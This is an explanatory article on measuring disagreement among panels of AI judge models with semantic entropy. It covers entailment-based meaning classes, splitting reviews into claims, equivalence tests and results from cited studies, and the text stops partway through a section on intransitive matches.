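# Measuring disagreement among AI judges by grouping their outputs into meaning classes

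## AI judges, meaning classes and entropy

An AI judge is a large language model asked to assess work such as a scientific paper, a proof or another model's code. Teams often give the same work to several judges, whose findings seldom match when they answer in free text. Semantic entropy is one way to measure how far they differ. To compute it, one samples several responses from each judge, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the responses are spread across the groups. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the measure for the narrower purpose of flagging questions that a single language model was likely to answer wrongly. The resulting number means something different for a panel of judges. Technical reviews also make the grouping harder, because changing one digit or unit can reverse a finding while barely altering the wording.

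### What judges produce, and why people use several

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) treats a judge as a function that takes the work being judged and its context (instructions, perhaps a scoring rubric) and returns an evaluation: a score, a label, a ranking, a preference between candidates or a written rationale. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) separates the evaluation result from the explanation of the reasoning and the feedback on how to improve the work, either of which can come with it. The same judge can give different responses to the same request, because a language model draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a probability distribution. An output is a single response from one judge.

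A single judge has its own biases. *Who judges the judges?* (2026) lists self-enhancement (favouring text like the judge's own), sensitivity to the order in which candidates appear, and a preference for certain styles. It also describes a 2024 proposal by Verga and colleagues, who replaced one large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. The panel agreed more closely with human judgements than the large judge did, at a seventh of the cost.

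Different models also notice different things. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) ran several models through the same reviewing software on the same papers. On average, the models all flagged the same 9.43 paragraphs per paper, while GPT-5.5 flagged another 6.36 that no other model did and Claude Opus 4.7 only 0.73. The value of an extra judge therefore depends heavily on which model it is. Panels of models are less varied than panels of people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They put the overlap between two AI reviewers at 21%, compared with 3.1% between two human reviewers.

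Measuring disagreement is useful in practice for deciding which cases need a second look, usually from a person with limited time. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had three judges examine 249 failed attempts by coding agents to write finite element programs, which engineers use to compute stresses and vibrations in structures. Each judge worked alone, picked labels from a fixed list of failure types and wrote a short rationale for each label. In 104 cases the three sets of labels were identical, and the researchers accepted them. They sent the other 145 to a fourth model for a fresh decision. That rule treats every difference alike, whether one judge added a minor label or all three gave incompatible explanations. A graded measure could be used to rank the 145 cases so that an engineer could review the most contested ones.

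Agreement among judges can also be misleading. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that when models have overlapping training text and similar training objectives, their consensus can be expected to drift away from human judgement, and that averaging over more such models should not close the gap. Low disagreement is therefore a reason to check other cases first, but only weak evidence that the judges are right.

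### Why scores are not enough

When AI judges return written findings as well as scores, the spread of the scores doesn't fully measure their disagreement. Two judges might each give a simulation program three out of five, one because the time step is too large and the other because the code applies the load to the wrong face. Their scores would match even though they had found different problems. Kim and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier studies of AI reviewers, which mostly checked whether the reviewers' scores or accept-or-reject recommendations matched those of people. Human verdicts are also an unreliable standard. When the NeurIPS machine-learning conference gave about a tenth of its submissions to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021, each committee rejected roughly half of what the other had accepted.

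The mismatch runs the other way as well. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), *JudgeProfile* (2026)

People and AI judges compared responses both attribute by attribute and overall. The two majorities matched on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons but on only 13 of 22 overall verdicts, so agreement on attributes did not guarantee agreement overall. Judges can also disagree because some are systematically stricter than others, which is how *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) explains the gap between Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. Three judges voted on whether answers satisfied individual assertions, and these two differed on 22.1% of them.

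Comparing the wording does not work either, so grouping free-text findings requires a test of whether they mean the same thing. "The time step is too large for the explicit scheme to stay stable" and "The explicit scheme is unstable because the time step is too large" state the same finding, but software that matches strings of text would count them as two.

### Entailment and meaning classes

The usual test for whether two texts belong in the same meaning class uses entailment. Text A entails text B if a reader who accepts A would accept B. Entailment can hold in only one direction. For example, "the service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "the service launched in 1998", but a reader who knows only the year cannot infer the day. Two-way entailment groups two texts only if each entails the other, so it puts these two in different classes.

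Software can make the decision with a natural language inference (NLI) model, which labels a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large, a small language model, after further training on a public collection of labelled sentence pairs. They ran it on each pair in both directions and attached the question to each answer, because "Paris" entails nothing by itself but entails "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?" A general-purpose language model can do the same job if the prompt asks whether one answer entails the other.

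"Means the same as" should behave as what mathematicians call an equivalence relation. Such a relation has three properties:

- It is reflexive: every text means the same as itself.
- It is symmetric: if A means the same as B, then B means the same as A.
- It is transitive: if A means the same as B, and B the same as C, then A means the same as C.

A relation that is reflexive, symmetric and transitive puts every item in a collection into exactly one class. Here each class is a meaning class, a set of outputs with the same meaning. Two-way entailment is symmetric by definition, but an NLI model's mistakes can break transitivity.

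### Shannon entropy

Once every output has a class, Shannon entropy measures how spread out the outputs are. If class k holds a share p_k of them, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. When all outputs fall in one class, that class has p = 1, the logarithm of 1 is zero, and H = 0 bits. When they split evenly between two classes, each class contributes −0.5 × log₂ 0.5 = 0.5, and H = 1 bit. An uneven split lands in between: eight outputs against two gives 0.72 bits. With K classes the entropy cannot exceed log₂ K, which it reaches when all the classes are the same size.

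### The original method, step by step

The first step is to send one prompt to one model M times and keep every output. Kuhn and colleagues set M to ten after finding no significant gain from more. The outputs have to vary, so the temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, must be above zero. Their best results came at a temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, so many answers were nonsense that the equivalence test was right in only 61 of the 100 cases they checked by hand.

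The software then groups the outputs. The first output opens a class. The software tests the second output against the first in both directions, and either adds it to that class or opens a new one. It tests each later output the same way against the first member of each existing class in turn. Checking one member per class is enough as long as equivalence is transitive, and it saves work, since ten outputs make 45 pairs.

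Each class then needs a probability. Where the model's token probabilities are available, the software multiplies them to get each output's probability, then adds the probabilities of the outputs in each class. These products shrink as outputs get longer, so Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, averaged the log-probabilities over the tokens and rescaled the class totals to sum to one. They also proposed a "discrete" version based on counts, in which a class with n of the M outputs gets probability n/M. If seven of a judge's ten outputs attribute the fault to the time step, two to the boundary condition and one to the mesh, the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. This version performed about as well and needs only the text of the outputs, so it suits judges available only through a commercial interface.

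The last step puts these probabilities into the entropy formula, which gives 1.16 bits for that judge. An example from Kuhn and colleagues shows what grouping contributes. A model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Treated as three different answers, these have an entropy of 1.36 bits. With the two Paris answers in one class the distribution is 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. (The paper prints 0.94 and 0.33 because it uses natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat.)

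The 2023 paper gave a different formula for estimating entropy from samples, an unweighted average of −log p over the classes found. Applied literally to the grouped Paris example, it gives 1.74 bits, although the maximum for two classes is 1 bit. The 2024 version weights each class by its probability. OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from the Oxford research group that produced both papers, reports much better results from the change.

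The main practical drawback is the amount of computation required. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that the method takes five to ten times as much computation as generating a single answer, mostly because of the repeated sampling.

### What the founding studies found

Kuhn and colleagues wanted to know when to trust a model's answer. They tested four models from the openly available OPT family, with 2.7 billion to 30 billion parameters, on about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA, where the model answers from memory, and CoQA, where it has a passage to consult. They scored each measure of uncertainty by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one, with 0.5 as chance. Semantic entropy reached 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Entropy over the wording, adjusted for length, reached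 0.80 and 0.75, so grouping answers by meaning gave a small gain. OATML later said that software bugs had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been.

The number of classes also differed between right and wrong answers. On TriviaQA, the model's answers fell into 1.9 classes on average for questions it got right and 3.9 for questions it got wrong. The researchers checked the equivalence test against 300 hand-labelled samples from each dataset, and it was right about 93% of the time on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. Those samples were short answers to factual questions, which are far easier to compare than paragraphs of technical criticism.

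Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and also change arbitrarily with the random seed. When asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model would sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which differs by one letter and is wrong. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over the wording and 0.698 for a method that asks the model whether its own answer is true.

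They then tested longer text, using GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-documented people. Resampling whole sentences did not work. One sample would describe a person's family and the next their profession, so the entropy rose even though the model was unsure only about the order of the facts. They therefore split the biographies into 150 single claims, 45 of which were false. For each claim, they had a model write questions that the claim would answer, collected new answers, and averaged the entropy over the questions. This detected false claims better than both baselines they tried. Written reviews pose the same difficulty because they also make many points in no fixed order.

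Both papers' designs miss consistent errors, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has an entropy of zero. The grouping can also be too fine for the purpose. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and another gave only 1998, and the software marked the model as uncertain although the question called for only the year.

### From one model to several judges

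Both studies sampled from one model at a time. With several judges, the software pools all their outputs and groups them by meaning, so the entropy describes the whole panel. That entropy can come from disagreement between judges or from one judge's outputs varying in meaning.

Suppose two judges each produce ten outputs per program. On one program, each judge blames the time step in five outputs and the boundary condition in the other five. On a second program, the first judge blames the time step all ten times and the second blames the boundary condition all ten times. Pooling both judges' outputs gives ten of each kind for either program, so the pooled entropy is 1 bit in both cases. On the first program, the uncertainty is within each judge, and clearer instructions or more information about the program might remove it. On the second, each judge is consistent but they contradict each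 other, which gives an engineer a specific question to settle. Subtracting the average of the judges' own entropies from the pooled entropy distinguishes the two cases, because it gives 0 bits for the first program and 1 bit for the second.

A system that checks only one judge at a time would miss the second case. *Who judges the judges?* describes one such system, proposed by Jung and colleagues in 2025, that passes work from cheaper judges to stronger ones when a judge's own confidence is too low. Two judges that are each consistent but contradict each other would never trigger this handoff.

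## Turning written reviews into comparable claims

### Giving every judge the same task

Entropy over a panel's outputs measures disagreement among the judges only if every judge has the same files, tools and instructions. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023), Liang, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4's comments on scientific papers with those of human reviewers. GPT-4 received only the first 6,500 tokens of each paper, while papers from the *Nature* journals averaged about 12,400 tokens. A judge cannot report a fault on a page it never received, but the omission would look like a difference of opinion.

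A difference in prompts can look like disagreement too. Suppose one judge is told to list errors that would change the results, and another is told to list every problem. The first lists the same two faults in each of its ten reviews, and the second lists the same twelve in each of its ten. Because each judge is consistent, all of the difference would count as disagreement between judges, even though the same model might have written both sets of reviews.

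*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) measured how much instructions matter by having twenty models review submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6 favoured accepting 82% of the papers when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code program, which adds its own background instructions, and 57% when a one-line prompt replaced them. Rerunning the model changed the verdict on only one paper. Claude Opus 5.5 did not change its ratings for any of the 24 papers when the instructions changed, so a prompt that affects one judge may not affect another. The two versions also differed far more from each other than either did between prompts, so there is reason to treat each version of a model as a separate judge.

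Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, tried five prompts on 984 submissions to language processing conferences. Scores from one model, GPT-OSS-120B, correlated with the closest human score at 0.24 on average across the prompts and at 0.35 with the best prompt. The standard deviation over repeated runs was 0.02 or less. Picking the best of five prompts after seeing the results exaggerates the gap somewhat. A team that must use two prompts can run one model with both and treat the results as two judges. Any disagreement between them beyond sampling noise comes from the prompts.

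### Sampling the outputs

Each output should come from a fresh session, so that no judge sees another's review or its own earlier ones. Farquhar and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 1, changing only the random seed. They also drew one answer at a temperature of 0.1, treated it as the model's best answer, and checked it for correctness. They did not find the method especially sensitive to these settings.

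In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues say about five samples is plenty, but that advice is based mainly on short answers. *IUQ* (2026) showed that, for long text, more samples made the scores for individual claims more accurate. One output per judge is too few to separate the two sources of entropy. Kim and colleagues collected one review per model for each paper, which was enough to measure overlap but not to show whether a difference between two models would recur in a rerun.

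Every judge should also supply the same number of outputs, or the pooled distribution will lean towards whichever judge supplied more. Judges also differ in how much their own outputs vary, so one judge's variability is a poor estimate of another's. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), each model reviewed ten papers ten times. The scores for a given paper had a standard deviation of about half a rating point for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

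### Why a whole review cannot be one unit

Two-way entailment works on short answers because each makes a single point, but a review makes many. Suppose two reviews of a finite element program both report that the time step is too large, the mesh is too coarse, the damping is missing and the density is in the wrong unit. The first also reports that the load acts on the wrong face, and the second that the solver stops too early. Neither review entails the other, because each contains a finding the other lacks. Two-way entailment therefore puts them in different meaning classes, as it would two reviews with nothing in common.

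Nearly every pair of reviews would likewise fall into different classes. Suppose a program has ten faults and a judge mentions each one independently with probability 0.8. Two of its reviews both mention or both omit a given fault with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, so they list exactly the same faults with probability 0.68¹⁰, or about 2%. The two reviews share 6.4 faults on average, yet ten such reviews would typically form nine or ten classes. Their entropy would be above 3 bits, close to the maximum of log₂ 10 = 3.32.

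*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) makes the related objection that a single uncertainty score for a long response cannot show which of its claims are wrong.

### Splitting a review into claims

Written reviews can be compared by splitting each one into claims and comparing the claims. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) gives three criteria for a good split. If the original text is true, every extracted claim must be true. The claims must cover everything verifiable in the text. Each claim must make sense on its own and keep the meaning it had in context.

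A judge might write, "It is too large for this scheme, and the clamped end is pinned." Cutting this sentence at the comma leaves "It is too large for this scheme", which can't be usefully compared with other claims until "it" is replaced. With the missing context added, the two claims might be "The 1 ms time step is too large for the explicit scheme" and "The program models the clamped end of the beam as pinned." *DecMetrics* (2025) describes adding this context either with a tool that links pronouns to the things they stand for or with a language model that rewrites the claim. The new claim must preserve any condition attached to the original finding.

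Suggested remedies should be separated from the faults they address. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers attached an explicit recommendation to 69% of the weaknesses they raised, and AI reviewers to at least 97%. One judge might write that the time step is too large and should be halved, and another that it is too large and the program needs an implicit scheme. The judges agree about the fault, but their full sentences do not entail each other because the remedies differ.

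Splitting reviews too little can also cause errors. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a fact-checking model tended to accept a claim with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. An equivalence test could similarly match "the time step is too large and the mesh is too coarse" with a claim about the time step alone.

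Asking judges for separate findings saves some of this work. Kim and colleagues told their AI reviewers to write each item as a claim followed by evidence, but they had to split the human reviews by hand, using bullet points, words such as "first" and paragraph breaks as cues.

Measured error rates for splitting text into claims are fairly low. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and 13 (3.2%) needed surrounding context to make sense. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking long answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 segments (9%). Five involved a slight change of meaning, three an incomplete split, two an unresolved reference and one an uninformative claim. Liang and colleagues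 tested extraction on 639 actual reviews. GPT-4 found 96.0% of the criticisms, and 97.7% of those it extracted were correct.

Small error rates add up over a panel. Three judges with ten outputs each and twelve claims per output produce 360 claims. At a rate of 3.2%, about 12 of those would be unclear on their own. The slight changes of meaning are more worrying for technical work, since one altered unit can make a correct finding false.

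### Matching claims to the same issue

The next step is to sort the claims by issue and calculate a separate entropy for each one. "The time step is too large" and "the mesh is too coarse" can both be true, but a single entropy calculation would count them as disagreement because they differ in meaning and so form two classes. "The time step is too large" and "the time step is small enough" belong in one calculation because they are competing answers to the same question. The entropies can then be averaged over the issues to describe the whole piece of work.

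Kim and colleagues divided each criticism into its target, the claim made about that target, and the evidence. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another says that its colours are hard to distinguish, the two criticisms have the same target but different claims. The researchers counted two criticisms as similar only if both target and claim matched. Matching on the target alone would have greatly overstated agreement, because three AI reviewers together addressed the targets of 83.0% of the human criticisms but made the same claim for only 46.3%.

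Liang and colleagues set the pattern for such studies in 2023. They used GPT-4 to extract a list of criticisms from each review, find matches between two lists, and rate each match from 5 to 10. The matching was too lenient at first, so they kept only matches rated 7 or higher. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 classify 65,704 pairs of items. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* pooled the concerns of a paper's human reviewers and measured how many of those concerns each review reproduced. The table shows why figures from the three studies are hard to compare.

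| Study and papers | What the percentage counts | Two humans | AI and human | Two AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, *Nature* journals | Comments in one review that another also makes | 28.6% | 30.9% | not reported |
| Liang and colleagues, ICLR | The same | 35.3% | 39.2% | not reported |
| Kim and colleagues, *Nature* journals | One human's items that another review also raises | 25.8% | 27.1% | not applicable |
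| Kim and colleagues, *Nature* journals | All pairs of items, one from each review | about 3% | 5.1% | 21% |
| *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, ICLR | Pooled human concerns that one review reproduces | 27% | 52% (GPT) | not applicable |
| *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, *Nature Communications* | The same | 14% | 33% (GPT) | not applicable |

Much of the spread comes from what each study counted. Two reviews with eight items each make 64 possible pairs. If two of those pairs match, the reviews share 25% of their items but only 3% of their pairs, and the latter is roughly the rate Kim and colleagues found for human reviewers. Shorter reviews raise the pairwise figure. The AI reviews in that study were limited to five items and averaged 4.2, while the human reviews averaged 8.8, so length could account for about a factor of two in the gap between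 21% for AI and 3% for humans, but most of the gap would remain. Length affects the other measures too. GPT's reviews in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews, and its coverage was close to the human level once the researchers controlled for this difference.

Matching is also less accurate than extraction. When Liang and colleagues checked 12,035 pairs of comments by hand, GPT-4 had found 87.8% of the true matches, but 22% of the matches it reported were wrong. People also disagree about some matches, with pairs of annotators giving the same answer 89.8% of the time.

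GPT-5.4 did better on the 164 pairs that Kim and colleagues labelled by hand, recognising 87.1% of similar pairs and 96.8% of dissimilar ones. But false matches can still outnumber true ones when few pairs truly match. If 30 of 1,000 pairs truly match, a model with those error rates would find 26 of them and wrongly match 31 of the other 970. Kim and colleagues corrected their overall percentages for this, but this correction cannot identify which matches are wrong, and grouping claims into meaning classes depends on the individual matches. Sorting by issue first helps because fewer unrelated pairs reach the equivalence test.

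The model that does the matching ideally should not be one of the judges, since it might favour its own reviews. Hatzel and colleagues used Qwen3.6-35B in both roles. They checked for this bias and found that Qwen's reviews did not get the highest match rates.

### Asking again about each claim

Farquhar and colleagues avoided matching claims across separate long texts. For their biographies, they returned to the model with questions about each claim:

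1. A language model lists the factual claims in the biography, each as a separate sentence. The researchers agreed with the split in every case.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer. The prompt tells it to avoid yes-or-no questions and to leave the specific facts of the claim out of the wording.
3. The model that wrote the biography answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
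4. Software groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning, using a looser test than two-way entailment, and computes the entropy.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

The procedure needs 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the 150 claims in the study. Farquhar and colleagues say the main source of error was the question writing, because some questions missed obvious aspects of the claim.

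The same steps could work for a panel of judges. If one judge reports that the time step is too large, a model could turn the claim into the question "What is the largest stable time step for this scheme, and how does the program's value compare?" Every judge would then answer it with access to the program. All the answers would address the same issue, even those from judges who hadn't mentioned the time step in their original reviews.

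### Faults that a judge does not mention

A judge that leaves a fault out of its review has neither affirmed nor denied it. It may have missed the fault, considered it too minor to list, or reached a length limit. In the study by Kim and colleagues, 26% of the AI reviewers' items had no counterpart in any human review. Experts judged 81.8% of those items correct, compared with 84.4% of the items that a human had also raised. An item's absence from the human reviews was therefore poor evidence that it was wrong.

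AI and human reviewers often omit points that the other raises. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared four AI agents with human reviewers on 72 student data-analysis projects. The simplest agent reported six or seven major findings per project that the human reviewer had not raised, and the human raised five to nine issues that none of the agents did. In a survey reported in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 49.4% of committee members at the AAAI-26 conference agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

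There are three ways to handle a missing claim, and they can give very different results. Suppose three judges each produce ten outputs. Judge A reports in all ten that the time step is too large, judge B reports it in five and omits it in the other five, and judge C never mentions it.

| Treatment | Pooled entropy | Average of the judges' own entropies | Disagreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
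| Separate "not raised" class | 1 bit | 0.33 bits | 0.67 bits |
| Leave silent outputs out | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Follow-up question; C always answers that the step is small enough | 0.92 bits | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Follow-up question; C always answers that it is too large | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The two follow-up rows assume that judges A and B always answer that the step is too large.

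With a "not raised" class, the entropy measures differences in what judges notice and choose to report, as well as in what they conclude. Adding the class requires no further sampling, but it makes the entropy sensitive to review length. After rewriting reviews in a neutral format, Guo counted a median of 27 weaknesses per paper from Claude Opus 5.5 and 12 from Opus 4.6. Even if all 12 weaknesses in a shorter review matched weaknesses in a review with 27, the other 15 would count as disagreements.

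Excluding outputs that don't address an issue restricts the measure to stated opinions. *AGSC* (2026) applies a similar rule to outputs from a single model. The software skips a sentence if the other outputs on balance neither support nor contradict it, unless the evidence leans far enough one way to justify splitting the sentence into smaller facts. With a panel, however, a fault that only one judge reports, but reports consistently, gets an entropy of zero, as if every judge had confirmed it. This could hide the most valuable finding in the reviews, so the entropy has to be reported with the number of judges that addressed each issue.

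A follow-up question comes closest to measuring whether the judges actually disagree, but it does not measure whether a judge would have noticed the fault unaided. A question that names the fault may also lead the judge to agree, though Farquhar and colleagues' restrictions on question wording reduce that risk. Their treatment of refusals suits judges less well. When more than half the answers to a question contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not provided", they set the uncertainty to its maximum. For a judge, "the program does not specify the damping" may be a firm finding, so it should have its own class.

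Follow-up questions also require many more outputs. Asking one question about each of 20 issues and collecting ten answers from each of three judges adds 600 outputs. An evaluator can reduce this number by leaving out silent outputs at first, recording how many judges raised each fault, and asking follow-up questions only about faults serious enough to change what an engineer would do.

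## Deciding which claims mean the same and grouping them

Software runs an equivalence test on pairs of claims about the same issue to decide whether they mean the same, then uses the results to group the claims into meaning classes. A false split puts claims with the same meaning in different classes, which usually makes the judges seem to disagree more than they do. A false merge puts claims with different meanings in the same class, which can hide a real disagreement.

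### Four equivalence tests

| Test | Input | Output | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment with an NLI model | Two claims with their question, in both orders | A label for each order, or a score from 0 to 1 | Entailment in both orders, or both scores above a cutoff |
| Prompted language model | The question, both claims and an instruction | Yes or no | "Yes" |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | One vector for each claim with its question | A number from −1 to 1 | Similarity at or above a cutoff, such as 0.95 |
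| Rule-based checker | Two answers in a fixed format | Match or no match | Identical entries, or entries within a stated tolerance |

For two-way entailment, Kuhn and colleagues require the NLI model to give the label "entailment" in both directions. *SePer* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which measures how much retrieved documents help a language model, uses the NLI model's entailment score instead. One text counts as entailing another if the score exceeds a chosen cutoff. Raising the cutoff gives fewer false merges but more false splits.

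Two claims should count as equivalent only if each entails the other, because a vague claim follows from many specific ones. For example, "the program pins the clamped end of the beam" and "the load acts on the wrong face" both entail "a boundary condition is wrong". A one-way test would match the vague claim with both specific claims, and so could put two unrelated faults in the same class.

The attached question gives a short answer such as "Paris" its meaning, and it can also help when comparing full sentences. For example, "the time step is above the stability limit" and "the computed motion will grow without bound" do not strictly entail each other, but both answer "no" to "Is this simulation stable?"

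Two-way entailment can still be too strict. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun. The answers name Earth, Saturn or Mars, so there should be three classes, but two-way entailment produced five. It separated, for instance, "The answer is Saturn" from "It is not Earth, it's Saturn". The second answer entails the first, but the NLI model did not find the reverse entailment, even though only one planet can be third. Reviewers often reject one answer while giving another, as in "the problem is the mesh, not the time step", so the same false split could occur in a panel.

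A prompted language model can compare two claims directly. *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o mini this way to mark answers as right or wrong. The model receives a question, the expected answer and a proposed answer, and must say only "yes" or "no" to whether the two answers mean the same in the context of the question. A similar prompt could compare claims from two judges. The reply may change from run to run or when the claims swap places. Asking in both orders and requiring "yes" each time removes the dependence on order but doubles the number of model calls.

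The third test relies on an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. For vectors u and v, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

and it equals 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. Abdaljalil and colleagues embed each answer together with its question and use a cutoff of 0.95. Of the cutoffs they tried between 0.70 and 0.95, the highest worked best for detecting wrong answers, and going above 0.95 made the results worse. The main advantage is speed, because the embedding model runs once per output, whereas an NLI model runs twice per pair. With 200 outputs, they report that their method was 60 times faster than existing ones.

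Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it cannot show that one claim is a more specific version of another. A claim and its denial can also have similar vectors, since they share most of their words. Attaching the same long question to both claims probably raises their similarity, so a cutoff that suits one question may not suit the next. Abdaljalil and colleagues warn that a fixed cutoff may fail on other data and that the method may not work for mathematical expressions or code.

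A rule-based checker needs no language model, but the judges have to answer in a fixed format. A form might have fields for the faulty line of the program, a fault type from a list, and a corrected value. The checker standardizes the entries, for instance by converting text to lowercase and converting units, and then compares them field by field. Its decisions are repeatable and easy to inspect. But it can't compare anything the form has no field for, and two judges can choose the same label for different reasons. In the finite element study by Hamdi and colleagues, a checker could have compared the judges' labels but not their written rationales.

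### How well the tests match human judgement

Dai and colleagues compared several tests on EVOUNA, a collection of answers to questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Five question-answering systems wrote the answers, and people marked whether each one meant the same as a reference answer. The table gives each test's agreement with those marks, averaged over the five systems.

| Test | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
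|---|---|---|
| Human | 96.2% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4 | 91.9% | 97.3% |
| Entailment with a DeBERTa model | 90.0% | 95.8% |
| Lexical match | 83.9% | 92.0% |
| Prometheus | 78.0% | 87.2% |
| BERTScore | 72.2% | 79.2% |
| Auto-J | 62.0% | 70.2% |

Lexical match compares the words themselves, and BERTScore compares embeddings. Prometheus and Auto-J are language models trained to grade answers. The BERTScore average for TriviaQA includes one figure, 93.5%, that is far above the other four and may be a misprint. The NLI model came within two percentage points of GPT-4, although it is much smaller and cheaper to run. But on Natural Questions it was wrong in 10% of cases, compared with about 4% for a person.

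Accuracy also depended on which system wrote the answers. On Natural Questions, the entailment test was right for 95.3% of the answers from DPR-FiD, an older question-answering system, but 87.0% of those from the chatbot BingChat. Lexical matching fell from 89.7% to 82.3% on the same answers. Grouping the outputs of a panel of judges could therefore produce more false splits or merges for one judge than for another, which would distort the comparison between them.

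These figures come from comparing an answer with a reference, whereas a panel requires comparing one model's output with another's. Kuhn and colleagues checked pairs of a model's own answers by hand and found similar accuracy, but those answers were also short and factual.

Overall accuracy can also hide opposite kinds of error. Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, measured true and false matches separately. He generated sentences listing a person's hobbies, shuffled the lists, and asked six language models which ones meant the same. Two sentences counted as equivalent if they listed the same hobbies in any order.

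| Model | Equivalent pairs it matched | Different pairs it matched |
|---|---|---|
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 96% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87% | 7% |
| Phi-3.5 | 67% | 1% |
| Command R | 61% | 5% |
| Ministral 3B | 99% | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 70B | 17% | 0% |

Ministral 3B matched nearly everything, so it would hide most disagreements. Llama made almost no false matches but missed five out of six true ones, so it would report disagreement where there was none. These are older models tested on artificial sentences, so the rates are probably a poor guide to current models, but they show why an evaluator needs to know both the rate of false matches and the rate of missed ones.

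The closest measurement to this task comes from Kim and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.4 wrongly matched 3.2% of dissimilar pairs of criticisms of scientific papers. Many of those pairs were presumably about unrelated matters. Claims about the same issue are harder to tell apart, so the rate of false matches among them could be higher.

A team can measure both rates on its own reviews by labelling a sample of pairs by hand. If the test wrongly matches 5% of 200 pairs that differ in meaning, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points. The sample should include pairs that differ only in a number, unit, condition or hedge, because ordinary paraphrases reveal little about how the test handles such differences.

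### Equivalence depends on the purpose

Whether two claims count as the same depends on how someone will use the result. Suppose five outputs report that a simulation program uses the wrong unit for the material's density, and five report that it applies the load to the wrong face. Someone deciding whether to accept the program's results can treat these claims as equivalent, since either fault is a reason to reject the results. There is then one class, and the entropy is 0 bits. An engineer repairing the program needs to change different lines for each fault, so there are two classes and the entropy is 1 bit.

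Liu makes a similar point about legal documents, which one could group by legal strategy even when they do not entail each other. With a prompted language model, it is easy to change the definition of "same meaning". If the claims are used to guide a repair, one could ask the model whether an engineer would make the same change to the program after reading either claim. If they are used to make a decision about the results, one could ask whether both claims would make the results unusable. An NLI model takes no such instruction, although attaching a different question to the claims may have some effect.

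If only the decision matters, it is often simpler to label each claim separately as "reject", "accept" or "unclear" and group the claims with the same label. Each claim has exactly one label, so the classes are always consistent, which comparing claims two at a time does not guarantee.

The evaluator should choose the purpose before looking at the outputs. Otherwise, they could raise or lower the reported disagreement by changing how fine the classes are.

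### When the matches contradict each other

Consider three claims about a program that computes the stress around a hole in a plate:

- A: "The mesh is too coarse near the hole."
- B: "The mesh near the hole does not resolve the stress there."
- C: "The program's stress value at the hole is unreliable because of the mesh."

An equivalence test might match A with B and B with C, but not A with C, because A contains nothing about stress. These matches are intransitive, so no set of classes can fit all three results. Any rule that accepts approximate matches can cause this. With a tolerance of 5%, for example, 1.00 matches 1.04 and 1.04 matches 1.08, but 1.00 does not match 1.08.

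The greedy method of Kuhn and colleagues compares each new output only with the first member of each existing class. Its result for these claims depends on their order:

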